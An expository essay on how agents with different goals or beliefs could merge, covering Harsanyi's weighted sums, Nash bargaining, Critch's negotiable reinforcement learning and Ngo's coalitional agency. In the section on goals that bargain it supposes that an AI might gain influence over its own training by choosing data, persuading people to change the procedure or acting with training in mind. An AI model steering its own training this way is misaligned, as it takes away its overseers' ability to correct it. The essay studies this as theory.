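An agent that hands its resources to a joint successor takes a different risk from one that installs a new planner. The successor may work exactly as designed and still serve the agent only in part, because it also has to serve someone else. Suppose two delivery firms, each with its own utility function, want a single program to run both their fleets. They have to decide what the program should maximize, if anything. Economists usually choose a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Ngo thinks this makes coalitions too rigid, and that agents who merged this way would have little reason to stay merged.

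### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual answer goes back to the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His theorem concerns a fixed set of members who compare lotteries, which give each outcome a probability. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists three conditions:

- The group's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
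- Each member's preferences obey them too.
- If every member finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, so does the group. If some member also strictly prefers A, the group strictly prefers A.

It follows that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' utility functions and the weights are positive. The third condition is called ex ante Pareto, because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out. Mongin (1994) gives a version that requires only that the group be indifferent whenever all its members are. The group's utility is then a weighted sum plus a constant, but the weights need not be positive.

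The theorem holds because an agent that maximizes expected utility values a fair coin toss between two outcomes at the average of their values. Suppose outcome X is worth 1 to the first firm and 0 to the second, and Y is the reverse. The group values X at 3, Y at 2, and an outcome worth nothing to either firm at 0. A fair toss between X and Y is then worth 0.5 to each firm and 2.5 to the group. Now suppose a third outcome, Z, is worth 0.5 to each firm for certain. Both firms are indifferent between Z and the toss, so the group must be too, and it values Z at 2.5. The same reasoning applies to every other case, so the group's utility function must be 3u₁ + 2u₂. The group can't value Z more highly for treating the firms equally, because it would then prefer Z to the toss when neither firm does.

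The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If the first firm doubles all its utility numbers, they still describe the same preferences, but the group has to halve the firm's weight to keep the group's ranking the same. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a utility scale for each member.

Moral philosophers disagree about what the sum measures. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding up well-being, a step earlier utilitarians had taken for granted. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a utility function derived from choices among lotteries need not measure well-being. Greaves replies that the word "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one. The two firms can ignore this dispute because they only want the program to act on their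 preferences. They still have to agree on the weights.

### Dividing a cake

Ngo's example has two members, Alice and Bob, whose utilities are each linear in how much cake they get. If Alice gets a share x of one cake, her utility is x and Bob's is 1 − x. With weight w on Alice, the merged agent maximizes

w · x + (1 − w) · (1 − x)

At w = 0.6 this sum equals 0.4 + 0.2x, so Alice gets the whole cake. At w = 0.4 Bob gets all of it. At w = 0.5 the sum is 0.5 for every x, so the merged agent doesn't care how it divides the cake. Ngo finds all three results unsatisfactory. The member who gets nothing would reject either of the first two, and in the third even a tiny outside incentive could move the entire cake from one member to the other.

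The trouble comes partly from the linear utilities. If each member's utility were the square root of its share, so that each extra slice added less than the one before, equal weights would give each member half, and a weight of 0.6 on Alice would give her about 69 percent. A critic of Ngo's argument pointed out that adding utilities works well in such cases, once the members have bargained over the weights.

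John Nash's bargaining solution, from 1950, divides the cake evenly even when the utilities are linear. It maximizes the product of the members' gains over what each would get without an agreement. If both would get nothing, the product is

x · (1 − x)

which peaks at x = 1/2 with a value of 0.25. If Alice could get a fifth of the cake without Bob's agreement, the product would be (x − 0.2)(1 − x), and she would end up with 60 percent. Doubling Alice's utility numbers doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the members don't need a common scale. They need to know each other's fallback options instead.

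Now suppose nobody can cut the cake. Giving it to either Alice or Bob yields a utility of 1 for one of them and 0 for the other, so the product is 0. A fair coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. A group that ranks lotteries by this product strictly prefers the toss to either of its possible outcomes.

The group multiplies the members' expected utilities. If it instead multiplied their utilities first and then took the expectation, it would be an ordinary expected utility maximizer with the utility function x(1 − x). But the toss would then score 0, since one member always ends up with nothing, while cutting the cake in half would score 0.25. Alice and Bob are each indifferent between those two options, so the group would violate Harsanyi's third condition. Multiplying expected utilities satisfies that condition, but the group then has to violate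 one of the axioms of expected utility.

### The independence axiom

It violates the independence axiom. For any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p below 1, the axiom requires a group to prefer A to B exactly when it prefers "C with probability p, otherwise A" to "C with probability p, otherwise B". The chance of C is the same in both options, so it shouldn't affect the comparison.

Let A be "Alice gets the cake", let B and C both be "Bob gets the cake", and let p = 1/2. The group is indifferent between A and B, as both score 0. Mixing A with C gives the fair toss, which scores 0.25, while mixing B with C still gives Bob the cake and scores 0. The group now prefers the first mixture to the second, which violates independence.

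*On The Independence Axiom* calls three of the four standard axioms relatively uncontroversial and says the conclusion depends mostly on the fourth, independence. The standard objection to independence, according to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, is that it conflicts with some preferences that seem rational. In Maurice Allais's examples, many people choose a sure gain over a good gamble but don't make the corresponding choice when both options are risky. The cake example raises a different objection, about fairness between members, that would apply even if every member obeyed the axiom. The economist Peter Diamond made a similar objection to Harsanyi in 1967.

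Scott Garrabrant rejects independence for this reason. He calls preferences geometrically rational if they rank lotteries by a geometric average of expected utilities under one or more utility functions. With two equally weighted members, this average is the square root of the product of their expected utilities, which gives the same ranking as the product. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer is the special case with one utility function.

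Garrabrant illustrates the idea with a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city, while Alice likes California about as much as Boston. The following utilities, invented for illustration, fit his story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
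| Bob | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Product | 6 | 10 | 20 |

Without the job, the couple would choose Boston. But if Bob has an 80 percent chance of an offer, and they plan in advance, the comparison changes:

| Plan if there is no offer | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.4 | 18.48 |
| Boston | 2 | 9 | 18 |

Because Bob already does so well in the likely case, the couple gives Alice her choice in the unlikely one. This violates independence, because the chance of California has reversed their preference between the other two cities.

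The usual defense of the axiom is that agents who violate it will lose money. Suppose the couple plans on Atlanta, the offer doesn't come, and someone will let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they reconsider from scratch, Boston scores 10 and Atlanta 6, so they pay for a plan they could have chosen for free. The coin toss has the same problem. Once Bob wins the toss, the group scores giving him the cake at 0 and a new toss at 0.25, so a group that kept reconsidering would never hand over the cake.

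Garrabrant answers that the couple won't pay the penny because they don't want to switch. Alice accepted a plan that strongly favored Bob in the California case, and moving to Atlanta is what she gets in return. The couple acts like the updateless agent that pays Omega after losing the coin flip. Garrabrant thinks that a couple who hadn't discussed Atlanta in advance could reasonably follow the plan they would have made. He also thinks a single person can treat their own conflicting preferences this way.

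One objector to his example suggests an insurance policy in which Bob takes Boston and pays Alice more than enough to make up for it, leaving both better off. Garrabrant agrees that if the two could trade utility freely at some rate, they should maximize the sum at that rate, but he assumes that no payment could make up for a decision this large. Another objector would keep the independence axiom by counting "Boston after no offer" and "Boston when an offer was never possible" as different outcomes. That restores the axiom, but only by letting the value of living in Boston depend on a job that Bob didn't get, which is close to Garrabrant's original claim.

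### Efficient mergers

A stronger objection is that the merged agent can be an expected-utility maximizer no matter what its members think is fair. If another merger would be better for both Alice and Bob, they should choose it, so any sensible agreement lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal agreements.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves that every policy on this frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. The proof assumes that the merged agent can choose at random between policies. We can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. By varying the odds of choosing each of two policies, the agent can reach every point on the line between them, so the set of points has no dents. At any point on the outer edge, we can then draw a straight line that touches the set without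 cutting into it, and the slope of this line gives the weights.

The married couple's plan is an example. If the weights are 0.8 for Alice and 0.2 for Bob, California is worth 3.6, Atlanta 2.8 and Boston 2.6. An ordinary maximizer with these weights would move to California if it could and otherwise to Atlanta, as the couple planned, and it wouldn't pay to switch. If California had never been possible, Boston would have had the highest Nash product, and the matching weights would have been about 0.71 and 0.29. The couple therefore violates independence when it chooses the weights, but an agent that then acts on those weights does not.

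For the linear cake, the frontier is a straight line, and every point on it has the same equally weighted sum, so the weights alone don't determine who gets what. The members could toss a coin and build an agent that serves only the winner. Wei Dai described a case in which two AIs would need to do this. One wants at least 60 percent of the universe made into paperclips, the other wants the same for staples, and neither gets any value from a smaller share. Suppose a merged agent could achieve the paperclip goal with probability 0.90 or the staple goal with probability 0.88. If it maximized the plain sum of the two AIs' utilities, it would always make paperclips, so the second AI would refuse to merge. With a fair coin toss, the AIs' chances of success would be 0.45 and 0.44, which may be much better than fighting.

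If Alice and Bob's utilities are linear, they should also accept much bigger gambles than most people would. Suppose the merged agent has 12 hours for baking. A cake takes one hour to bake for one of them and two hours for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one whose cakes take one hour. Dividing the hours evenly gives Alice either 6 cakes or 3, an average of 4.5. Baking only the one-hour cakes gives her 12 or none, an average of 6. Bob's averages are the same, so both prefer the agent that doesn't care how the cakes are split, even though one of them will get nothing.

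Ngo accepts this reasoning for idealized bargaining, but he thinks it fails when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. He gives three reasons:

- Each member gains by misreporting its utilities or costs, and in practice the only way to learn them is to ask.
- A member who finds out that it won't get any more cake has a strong reason to leave.
- An ally of Alice's could sell the coalition cheaper pies on the condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's resources to feeding her.

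These points concern how Harsanyi's theorem is applied and don't contradict it. The theorem applies to a group whose members' utilities are already known, and it doesn't cover whether anyone would join or stay. But Ngo's complaint that a weighted sum can't include a value for fairness concerns the theorem itself, because a group that strictly prefers a fair coin toss to either of its outcomes doesn't meet the theorem's first condition.

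The practical problems also affect the alternatives. Under Nash's product, Alice gets 60 percent of the cake instead of half if she convinces Bob that she could get a fifth of it without him. The loser of Garrabrant's coin toss has as much reason to leave as the loser under a sum. In tiling terms, the loser no longer trusts the merged agent, because it would now change that agent if it could. Ngo's reply therefore supports his own proposal better than it supports multiplying utilities instead of adding them, which it does little to support. Under his proposal, the members bargain over a way of making decisions, such as votes or auctions, that gives each of them some control later on.

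### Members with different beliefs

Harsanyi's lotteries have probabilities that everyone agrees on. But two agents that want to merge may have different beliefs as well as different goals, and then maximizing a fixed weighted sum of their utilities may not be Pareto efficient.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show this with another cake. A robot will either give the whole cake to Alice or Bob or cut it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the color. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects

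0.9 · 30 + 0.1 · 0 = 27

which is better than the 20 from an even split. No fixed weights lead to this arrangement. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the cake whatever its color. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it cuts the cake, and above 2/3 Alice gets everything. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 the robot is indifferent between two of these options, but even if it used the color to choose between them, one member would expect at most 20.

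Critch's framework, called negotiable reinforcement learning, gives the general rule. Each member has its own utility function and its own model of how the world works, and each judges the merged agent's policy by its own model before the agent starts. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A policy is Pareto-optimal under these conditions if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the agent always picks the action that maximizes

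w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁(u₁ | o) + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂(u₂ | o)

Here o is everything the agent has observed so far, P₁(o) is the probability the first member's model assigned to those observations given the agent's actions, and E₁ is an expectation under that model. The agent therefore uses each member's beliefs to work out what that member would want, and multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member's model assigned to the observations.

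This follows from the earlier result that a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes w₁ · E₁(u₁) + w₂ · E₂(u₂). Before the agent has seen anything, each member's expectation is a sum over possible observations, weighted by the probability that member assigns to each. The agent's behavior after seeing o affects only the terms for o, which are multiplied by P₁(o) and P₂(o).

Suppose the two delivery firms start with equal weights. The first gives a probability of 0.8 to heavy traffic tomorrow, and the second gives it 0.2. The traffic is heavy, so the new weights are in the ratio

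0.5 · 0.8 : 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.4 : 0.1

or 0.8 and 0.2 once we scale them to add up to 1. If the same thing keeps happening, the first firm soon has nearly all the influence:

| Days of heavy traffic | First firm's weight | Second firm's weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.015 |

If traffic had been light on the second day, the weights would have gone back to 0.5 each. By the tenth straight day of heavy traffic, the second firm's weight would be less than one in a million.

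Both firms would have agreed to this beforehand, because each expects, by its own forecast, that its weight after one day will be 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68 on average. Critch compares the policy to a device for settling bets, with influence over the agent as the stake. When the members have the same beliefs, they have nothing to bet on, so the weights stay fixed and the policy reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

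The weights on the members shift by the same arithmetic that Bayes' rule uses to update the probabilities of rival theories. The merged agent behaves like a single agent that thinks one hidden coin has determined both how the world works and whose goals are right. Each member's utility function and the rule for shifting weight between members stay fixed, but the merged agent has no fixed utility function over what happens in the world.

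Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such an agent on a simulated frozen lake, a grid on which it moves one square at a time. The first member wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work. The second wanted goal 2 and believed that each move would fail with probability 0.2. In the first run, every move worked. The agent headed for goal 2 at first, but turned toward goal 1 after eight moves. Each success multiplied the first member's weight relative to the second's by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so after eight moves it had grown about sixfold. In the second run, moves could fail, and the first one did. The first member had given that a probability of zero, so its weight fell permanently to zero.

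### What happens to the worse predictor

A member that predicts badly loses influence over the group's goals as well as its predictions. The second delivery firm may have been wrong only about traffic, but the joint program now also gives little weight to which parcels that firm wants delivered first. Its forecasts may have been worse just because it had less data or a slower computer, as could happen to people who merged with an AI system. The shift follows from choosing a policy that both members found as attractive as possible by their own beliefs at the start, and Critch's result gives no moral reason for it.

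Greaves reports that Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont reject ex ante Pareto because they think a group should defer to its members' tastes but not to their factual beliefs. The cake bet supports their objection. Whatever color the cake is, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while an even split produces 40. If red and green are equally likely, each member can expect 15 from the bet, compared with 20 from the split. Both members prefer the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the color.

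Alice and Bob could avoid such a bet by pooling their information first. Critch assumes that they have already done this and still disagree. If they haven't, and Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't, she should learn from his forecasts instead of betting against them, and she might give up some of her weight to find out what he knows. Critch adds that the members still need to consider what each could get without an agreement, since even a policy that ignores Bob can be Pareto-optimal. They also need a way to keep each other honest about their beliefs and utilities, according to Critch.

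The agreement is also hardest to keep once the bets have been settled. During the first frozen-lake run, Desai and colleagues used the second member's own beliefs to estimate how well it would expect to do in the rest of the run. The estimate was high until the agent turned toward goal 1, and then it fell sharply. Desai and colleagues suggest that a member in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell likewise expect explicit bets to lead to better contracts only if the members remain willing to uphold them afterwards.

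Members could reduce the temptation by betting less. Suppose the robot honors the cake bet with probability one half and otherwise cuts the cake in half. Alice and Bob then each expect 23.5 beforehand, compared with 27 from the full bet. But if the cake turns out red, Bob still expects 10 from staying in the agreement, whereas the full bet would have left him with nothing. The smaller bet isn't Pareto-optimal by their original beliefs, but Bob has a reason to stay as long as he expects less than 10 from leaving.

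## How a coalition would form beliefs, choose actions and keep agreements

In a weighted sum, each coalition member's weight is fixed at the start. Ngo would instead give members a continuing say in how the group decides, so that a member who loses one bet still has a reason to stay for the next decision. He presented this idea in a 2024 essay on how the goals inside one agent might bargain as the agent learns, and a 2025 essay proposing rules by which subagents could form beliefs, choose actions and settle on values.

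### Goals that bargain

The 2024 essay *Coalitional agency* starts from the trade-off the theist faced between loyalty to old goals and the convenience of simpler ones. Ngo uses the term "systematization" for replacing many old goals with fewer, more general ones. He expects that unchecked systematization would turn a highly intelligent AI into a "squiggle-maximizer", which pursues one very simple goal that people would find worthless.

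He makes three assumptions about what might hold it back:

- Goals behave like subagents. They look after their own interests and understand their situation well enough to try to preserve themselves.
- The agent also has a goal of systematizing its goals, which has to bargain with the others.
- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behavior, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily goals can make binding agreements.

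Suppose the van program wants to deliver on time and to keep its vans away from a school in the mornings. The systematizing goal proposes merging the two into "minimize total inconvenience to the public." The school goal would lose out, because the merged rule might allow a van at the school gate if that saved a hundred customers a short wait. The school goal could refuse, or accept on condition that the merged rule counts danger to children very heavily. Either way, the program's values change only as far as the affected goals agree.

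The outcome depends heavily on which goals had influence early on. A simple goal that secured its position early can remain influential after other subagents have become much more intelligent. Ngo compares this to his childhood goals, which still affect what he does. The squiggle-maximizer is a limiting case, in which the systematizing goal has an arbitrarily strong bargaining position.

Slow change can still add up. If the school goal loses 1 percent of what it has at each revision, 100 revisions leave it with 37 percent of what it started with. The frame doesn't limit the total loss, and it protects a badly chosen early goal just as much as a good one.

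Ngo raises an objection to each assumption. One is that it's already controversial whether AI systems understand their own situation, so supposing that parts of them do is even more speculative. He answers that people's inner conflicts are hard to describe without supposing that parts of a person have something like this understanding. He finds the assumption plausible for large subagents, such as a whole worldview, and less plausible for smaller ones.

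The objection to the bargaining assumption is that an AI may have no control over how its goals develop. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, doesn't require the network's consent. Ngo replies that an AI could gain influence over its training in the long run. It might select or write the training data, persuade people to change the procedure, or choose what to try and how to think based on how training will then change it.

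Nobody outside the agent enforces its binding agreements. A later self will be under great pressure to break a promise made by an earlier, badly mistaken self, and the earlier self was probably not clever enough to predict whether the later one would keep it. Ngo hopes that a symmetry between past and future selves can enforce the agreements instead.

### Rules that reward honesty

In the 2025 proposal, members bargain over procedures instead of outcomes because they can't foresee every decision they will face. They might put each member in charge of one type of decision, take votes, or let one member choose whom to delegate to. Ngo wants the procedure to be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by taking part honestly.

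His simplest example is "I cut, you choose." If Alice cuts a cake into two pieces that she values equally, she gets half the value to her whichever piece Bob takes. But this rule rewards honesty only when she doesn't know Bob's tastes. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Bob wants only chocolate, and Alice likes both equally. She can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first, and Alice gets nearly three quarters of the cake.

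A critic of the proposal adds that incentive compatibility alone excludes very little. Take any procedure in which members gain by lying, and add a device that asks each member for its true preferences and then tells the best lies on its behalf. Members can now be honest with the device, and the outcomes are the same as before. Economists call this the revelation principle. The proposal therefore depends on the particular rules Ngo picks, which are these:

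| Task | Rule | What members put in | What comes out | Manipulation it discourages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form beliefs | Prediction market | Trades, paid for with their own money | Prices, read as probabilities | Overstating one's confidence |
| Choose actions | Auction | A plan and a bid | One plan and an estimate of its value | Overstating what a plan will achieve |
| Settle values | Random ballot | A vote for one option | A probability for each option | Voting for something other than one's favorite |

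### Beliefs from a market

The usual way to combine conflicting predictions is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident ones. Suppose one subagent gives the highway a 60 percent chance of being clear and another gives it 20 percent. With equal weights, the average is 40 percent. The first subagent can raise the average to 60 percent by claiming to be certain that the highway is clear.

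In a market, a subagent that exaggerates its beliefs expects to lose money. A share that pays $1 if the highway is clear is worth 60 cents to the first subagent, so if it buys at 80 cents to push the price up, it expects to lose 20 cents per share. Subagents can also specialize in the questions they know best, and they profit from removing any inconsistency between prices. Logical induction models such a market.

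However, the coalition also uses these prices to decide what to do. If the first subagent gains $5 whenever the vans take the highway and can make that happen by losing $2 on bad trades, it will make those trades. The other subagent can profit by selling to it, which makes the distortion more expensive but doesn't rule it out. A market also can't determine which goals are right, since no event settles that question.

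### Actions from an auction

A trader can profit from predicting any single aspect of a plan, but someone has to control the whole plan to carry it out. If one subagent loads the vans for the highway and another sends them along the river, both plans fail. Ngo therefore wants subagents to bid for the right to have a whole plan carried out, using a mechanism from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023).

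Their agent faces one decision after another. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. They call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
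- It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. Over those tests, the total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

The agent may therefore ignore an attractive promise only if the hypothesis that makes it has a bad enough record.

The auction achieves this by giving each hypothesis some wealth. A hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Suppose the highway subagent always promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5, while the ring-road subagent promises 0.6 and delivers 0.6. Both start with a wealth of 2:

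| Round | Highway's wealth | Highway's bid | Winner | Reward | Highway's wealth afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | Highway | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | Highway | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Highway | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Highway | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Ring road | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The table leaves out a small allowance that every hypothesis receives each round, which eventually gives even a bankrupt one another try. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n · i²) in round n. If the highway is number 1 and the agent is at round 100, the highway can outbid the ring road again after about 10 more rounds. At round 10,000, it needs about 1,000 more.

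The allowance also limits overestimation. Whenever the agent's estimate is too high, the winning hypothesis loses the difference, and hypotheses can lose only what they have received. If they start with nothing, the allowances over the first 1,000 rounds total about 12.3, so the agent has overestimated by at most 0.012 per round on average. After a million rounds, this average is at most about 0.00002.

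This agent can handle a problem that an agent with perfect self-knowledge can't. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1/2 for certain, and another gives 1 if the agent's program would choose the certain option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its choice in advance would always want to do the opposite. A similar environment broke the condition that Eisenstat's tiling argument needed. But one hypothesis recommends the certain option and promises 1/2, which that option always gives. A BRIA that covers this hypothesis can reject it only finitely often, so the BRIA's estimate must eventually stay at 1/2 or more. Since the BRIA doesn't overestimate, it must also get at least that much on average, so it must take the certain option nearly always, and the theory can show this without specifying what the other option would have given.

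Ngo relies on a rational subagent not bidding more than it expects to receive, but it may bid less. If the winner pays its own bid, a subagent that expects 0.9 and faces a rival bid of 0.60 does better to bid 0.61. Underbidding hardly matters in Oesterheld and colleagues' setting, because the agent covers every hypothesis that a fast program could compute, including others that recommend the same plan and bid slightly more. A coalition with a handful of members lacks this competition. Charging the winner the second-highest bid would help, since a subagent's best strategy in a single auction is then to bid what it expects to receive. Oesterheld and colleagues say they chose the simpler format for convenience and that a second-price auction would work as well.

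The theory has three limits that matter more for tiling. First, the agent is myopic, so it learns to pick whatever gives the most reward now, regardless of the effect on later decisions, even though self-modification matters mostly through those decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an auction over combinations of decisions could take these effects into account, but their theorems don't cover such an auction. Second, the guarantees hold only in the long run. Third, the agent has to test every hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, so it will eventually test one that recommends emptying the depots into the river and promises a reward of 1.

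### Values from a ballot

The auction needs a reward, so the coalition has to decide what counts as a good result. Ngo expects voting to be the best way to do this. He takes the form of the vote from work on moral uncertainty, where the members are ethical theories. Bostrom (2009) proposed an inner parliament as a metaphor that seemed roughly right. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use bargaining theory to develop Bostrom's metaphor.

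Without negotiation, the rule makes honesty the best policy. A ballot matters only if the lottery picks it, and then it decides everything, so each voter should name its favorite. With negotiation, voters can do better. Let two subagents have one ballot each, and let each value its own option at 1, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. If both vote for their own option, each expects

0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5

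If both vote for the compromise, each gets 0.7 for certain. Ngo concludes that pairs of subagents have an incentive to switch their votes together, and that many such deals would build up coalitions within the coalition. But we also have to check what happens if only one of them switches:

| | B votes for the compromise | B votes for its own option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A votes for the compromise | A 0.7, B 0.7 | A 0.35, B 0.85 |
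| A votes for its own option | A 0.85, B 0.35 | A 0.5, B 0.5 |

A gets 0.15 more by voting for its own option whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting but both end up worse off if both defect. The ballot makes the compromise attractive, but the members will reach it only if they can make a binding deal.

Newberry and Ord value the lottery because it gives a majority a reason to bargain. Suppose a majority has 90 percent of the votes and could accept a compromise worth 0.95 to it and 0.5 to the minority. Under ordinary voting, the majority gets its own way, which it values at 1, and has no reason to compromise. Under the lottery, the majority expects 0.9 and the minority 0.1, so both gain from the compromise.

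In Newberry and Ord's main example, a diner chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 percent credence to a view on which only human welfare counts, 30 percent to one that includes vertebrates, 10 percent to one that includes all animals, and 20 percent to a ban on pork. The clams are permissible on views that add up to 50 percent, and the curry on views that add up to only 30. Newberry and Ord still expect the delegates to settle on the curry, because none would strongly object to it.

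A lottery can also choose an option with almost no support. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates negotiate as though a lottery will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. They admit that members of a real parliament would see through this, but they can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. They set aside voters' incentives to misrepresent their preferences in the same way. Ngo can't do either because his subagents understand their situation, and one with 60 percent of the votes would soon notice that it always wins.

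Ngo's alternative is to score a plan by how closely its likely results match the probabilities. If the votes are evenly divided between two options, a plan that tosses a fair coin scores better than one that always favors the same side. A weighted sum can't express this preference for fairness.

The ballot is also vulnerable to threats, as Ngo acknowledges. Suppose A values a harmful option at −1 and B values it at 0.9. If B says that it will vote for this option, A's expected value without a deal falls from 0.5 to 0, while B's falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. Before the threat, A would have refused any deal worth less than 0.5 to it, but now it should accept anything above 0. Subagents therefore have a reason to begin with extreme positions.

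Another difficulty concerns repeated change. Newberry and Ord describe three equally strong theories with the following rankings:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

If the parliament decides by majority vote between two options at a time, two thirds of it will vote to replace A with C, then C with B, and then B with A. An agent that revised its goals this way could approve every change, use resources on each, and end up where it started. Newberry and Ord say that the problem disappears if the parliament settles all its decisions at once, but that nobody could work out what it would decide. The same difficulty led Ngo to have members bargain over procedures.

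### The coalitional agency hypothesis

Ngo hypothesizes that if agents that maximize expected utility bargained ideally over how to make decisions together, they would in many cases arrive at something like this combination of market, auction and ballot. We could then describe the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the results of the vote as its goals. No one has proved the hypothesis yet, and Ngo calls the work vague and tentative.

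Ngo's main evidence is Critch's result that members with different beliefs should bet their influence on their predictions. Ngo takes this to suggest that such bargaining leads by default to some form of prediction market. The result only partly supports one part of the design, because Critch assumes that the members already know each other's beliefs and utilities, so the market's advantage in getting honest reports plays no role. Critch's members also bet their influence, whereas Ngo doesn't specify whether a subagent that loses money in the market also loses votes. If it does, a poor forecaster's values gradually disappear from the coalition; otherwise, the coalition isn't following Critch's Pareto-optimal policy, and the result is weaker evidence for the design.

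### Keeping agreements when members grow apart

The compromise in the ballot example lasts only while neither member goes back to voting for its own option. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two BRIAs play a game repeatedly, they can settle into any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. In the ballot example, each can guarantee itself 0.5, so they can learn to vote for the compromise and get 0.7. In the proof, whenever one agent tests the hypothesis that recommends voting for its own option, the other votes for its own option in the same round. The test earns 0.5 instead of the 0.85 the hypothesis promised, so the hypothesis gets a bad record. This doesn't depend on fear of later punishment, since the agents are myopic.

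This holds even if one agent considers far more hypotheses than the other. A weak member also gets at least 0.5 on average in the long run, provided it covers the simplest hypotheses. But the proof constructs a pair of agents that coordinate their tests, and doesn't show that an ordinary pair would. An ordinary pair could instead end up with a pattern barely better than 0.5. And a weak member gets 0.5 because it holds half the votes, so it loses this protection if a more capable member can change the voting rules.

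Ngo's own argument for lasting agreements is that if an agent breaks its past self's commitments, it has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. He thinks that many agents might therefore settle on keeping commitments, though he isn't sure that such a convention exists.

We can state what the argument requires. Let c be the cost to the present self of honoring an old commitment, and b the benefit to it if its successor honors the ones it makes. Let p₁ be the probability that the successor will do so if the present self keeps its word, and p₀ the probability if it doesn't. Keeping the commitment pays if

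(p₁ − p₀) · b > c

If b is 10 and c is 1, keeping its word is worthwhile for an agent only if doing so raises its successor's reliability by more than 10 percentage points. Ngo argues that c becomes small as agents grow more capable, because a smarter agent with more resources can satisfy its past selves while giving up little. That is plausible if their wishes are modest. But p₁ − p₀ may shrink too, since a successor that reasons very differently has less reason to follow its predecessor's example. For an agent that knows it will have no successor, b is 0, so it lacks this reason to keep its promises. If its predecessor can foresee this, the predecessor also has less reason to keep its own promises, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, back to the first.

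UDT offers a way to avoid this calculation. Ngo summarizes its main advice as "respect your past selves", including past selves that never existed. He also cites Garrabrant's view that an agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself will become updateless. This reasoning may carry over to coalitions, but the tiling theorems for UDT assume that the earlier and later selves have the same utility function. In the coalitional frame, goals change, so the later self may not care about what the earlier one tried to protect. Ngo also asks whether coalitions would race each other to commit first, as updateless agents may.

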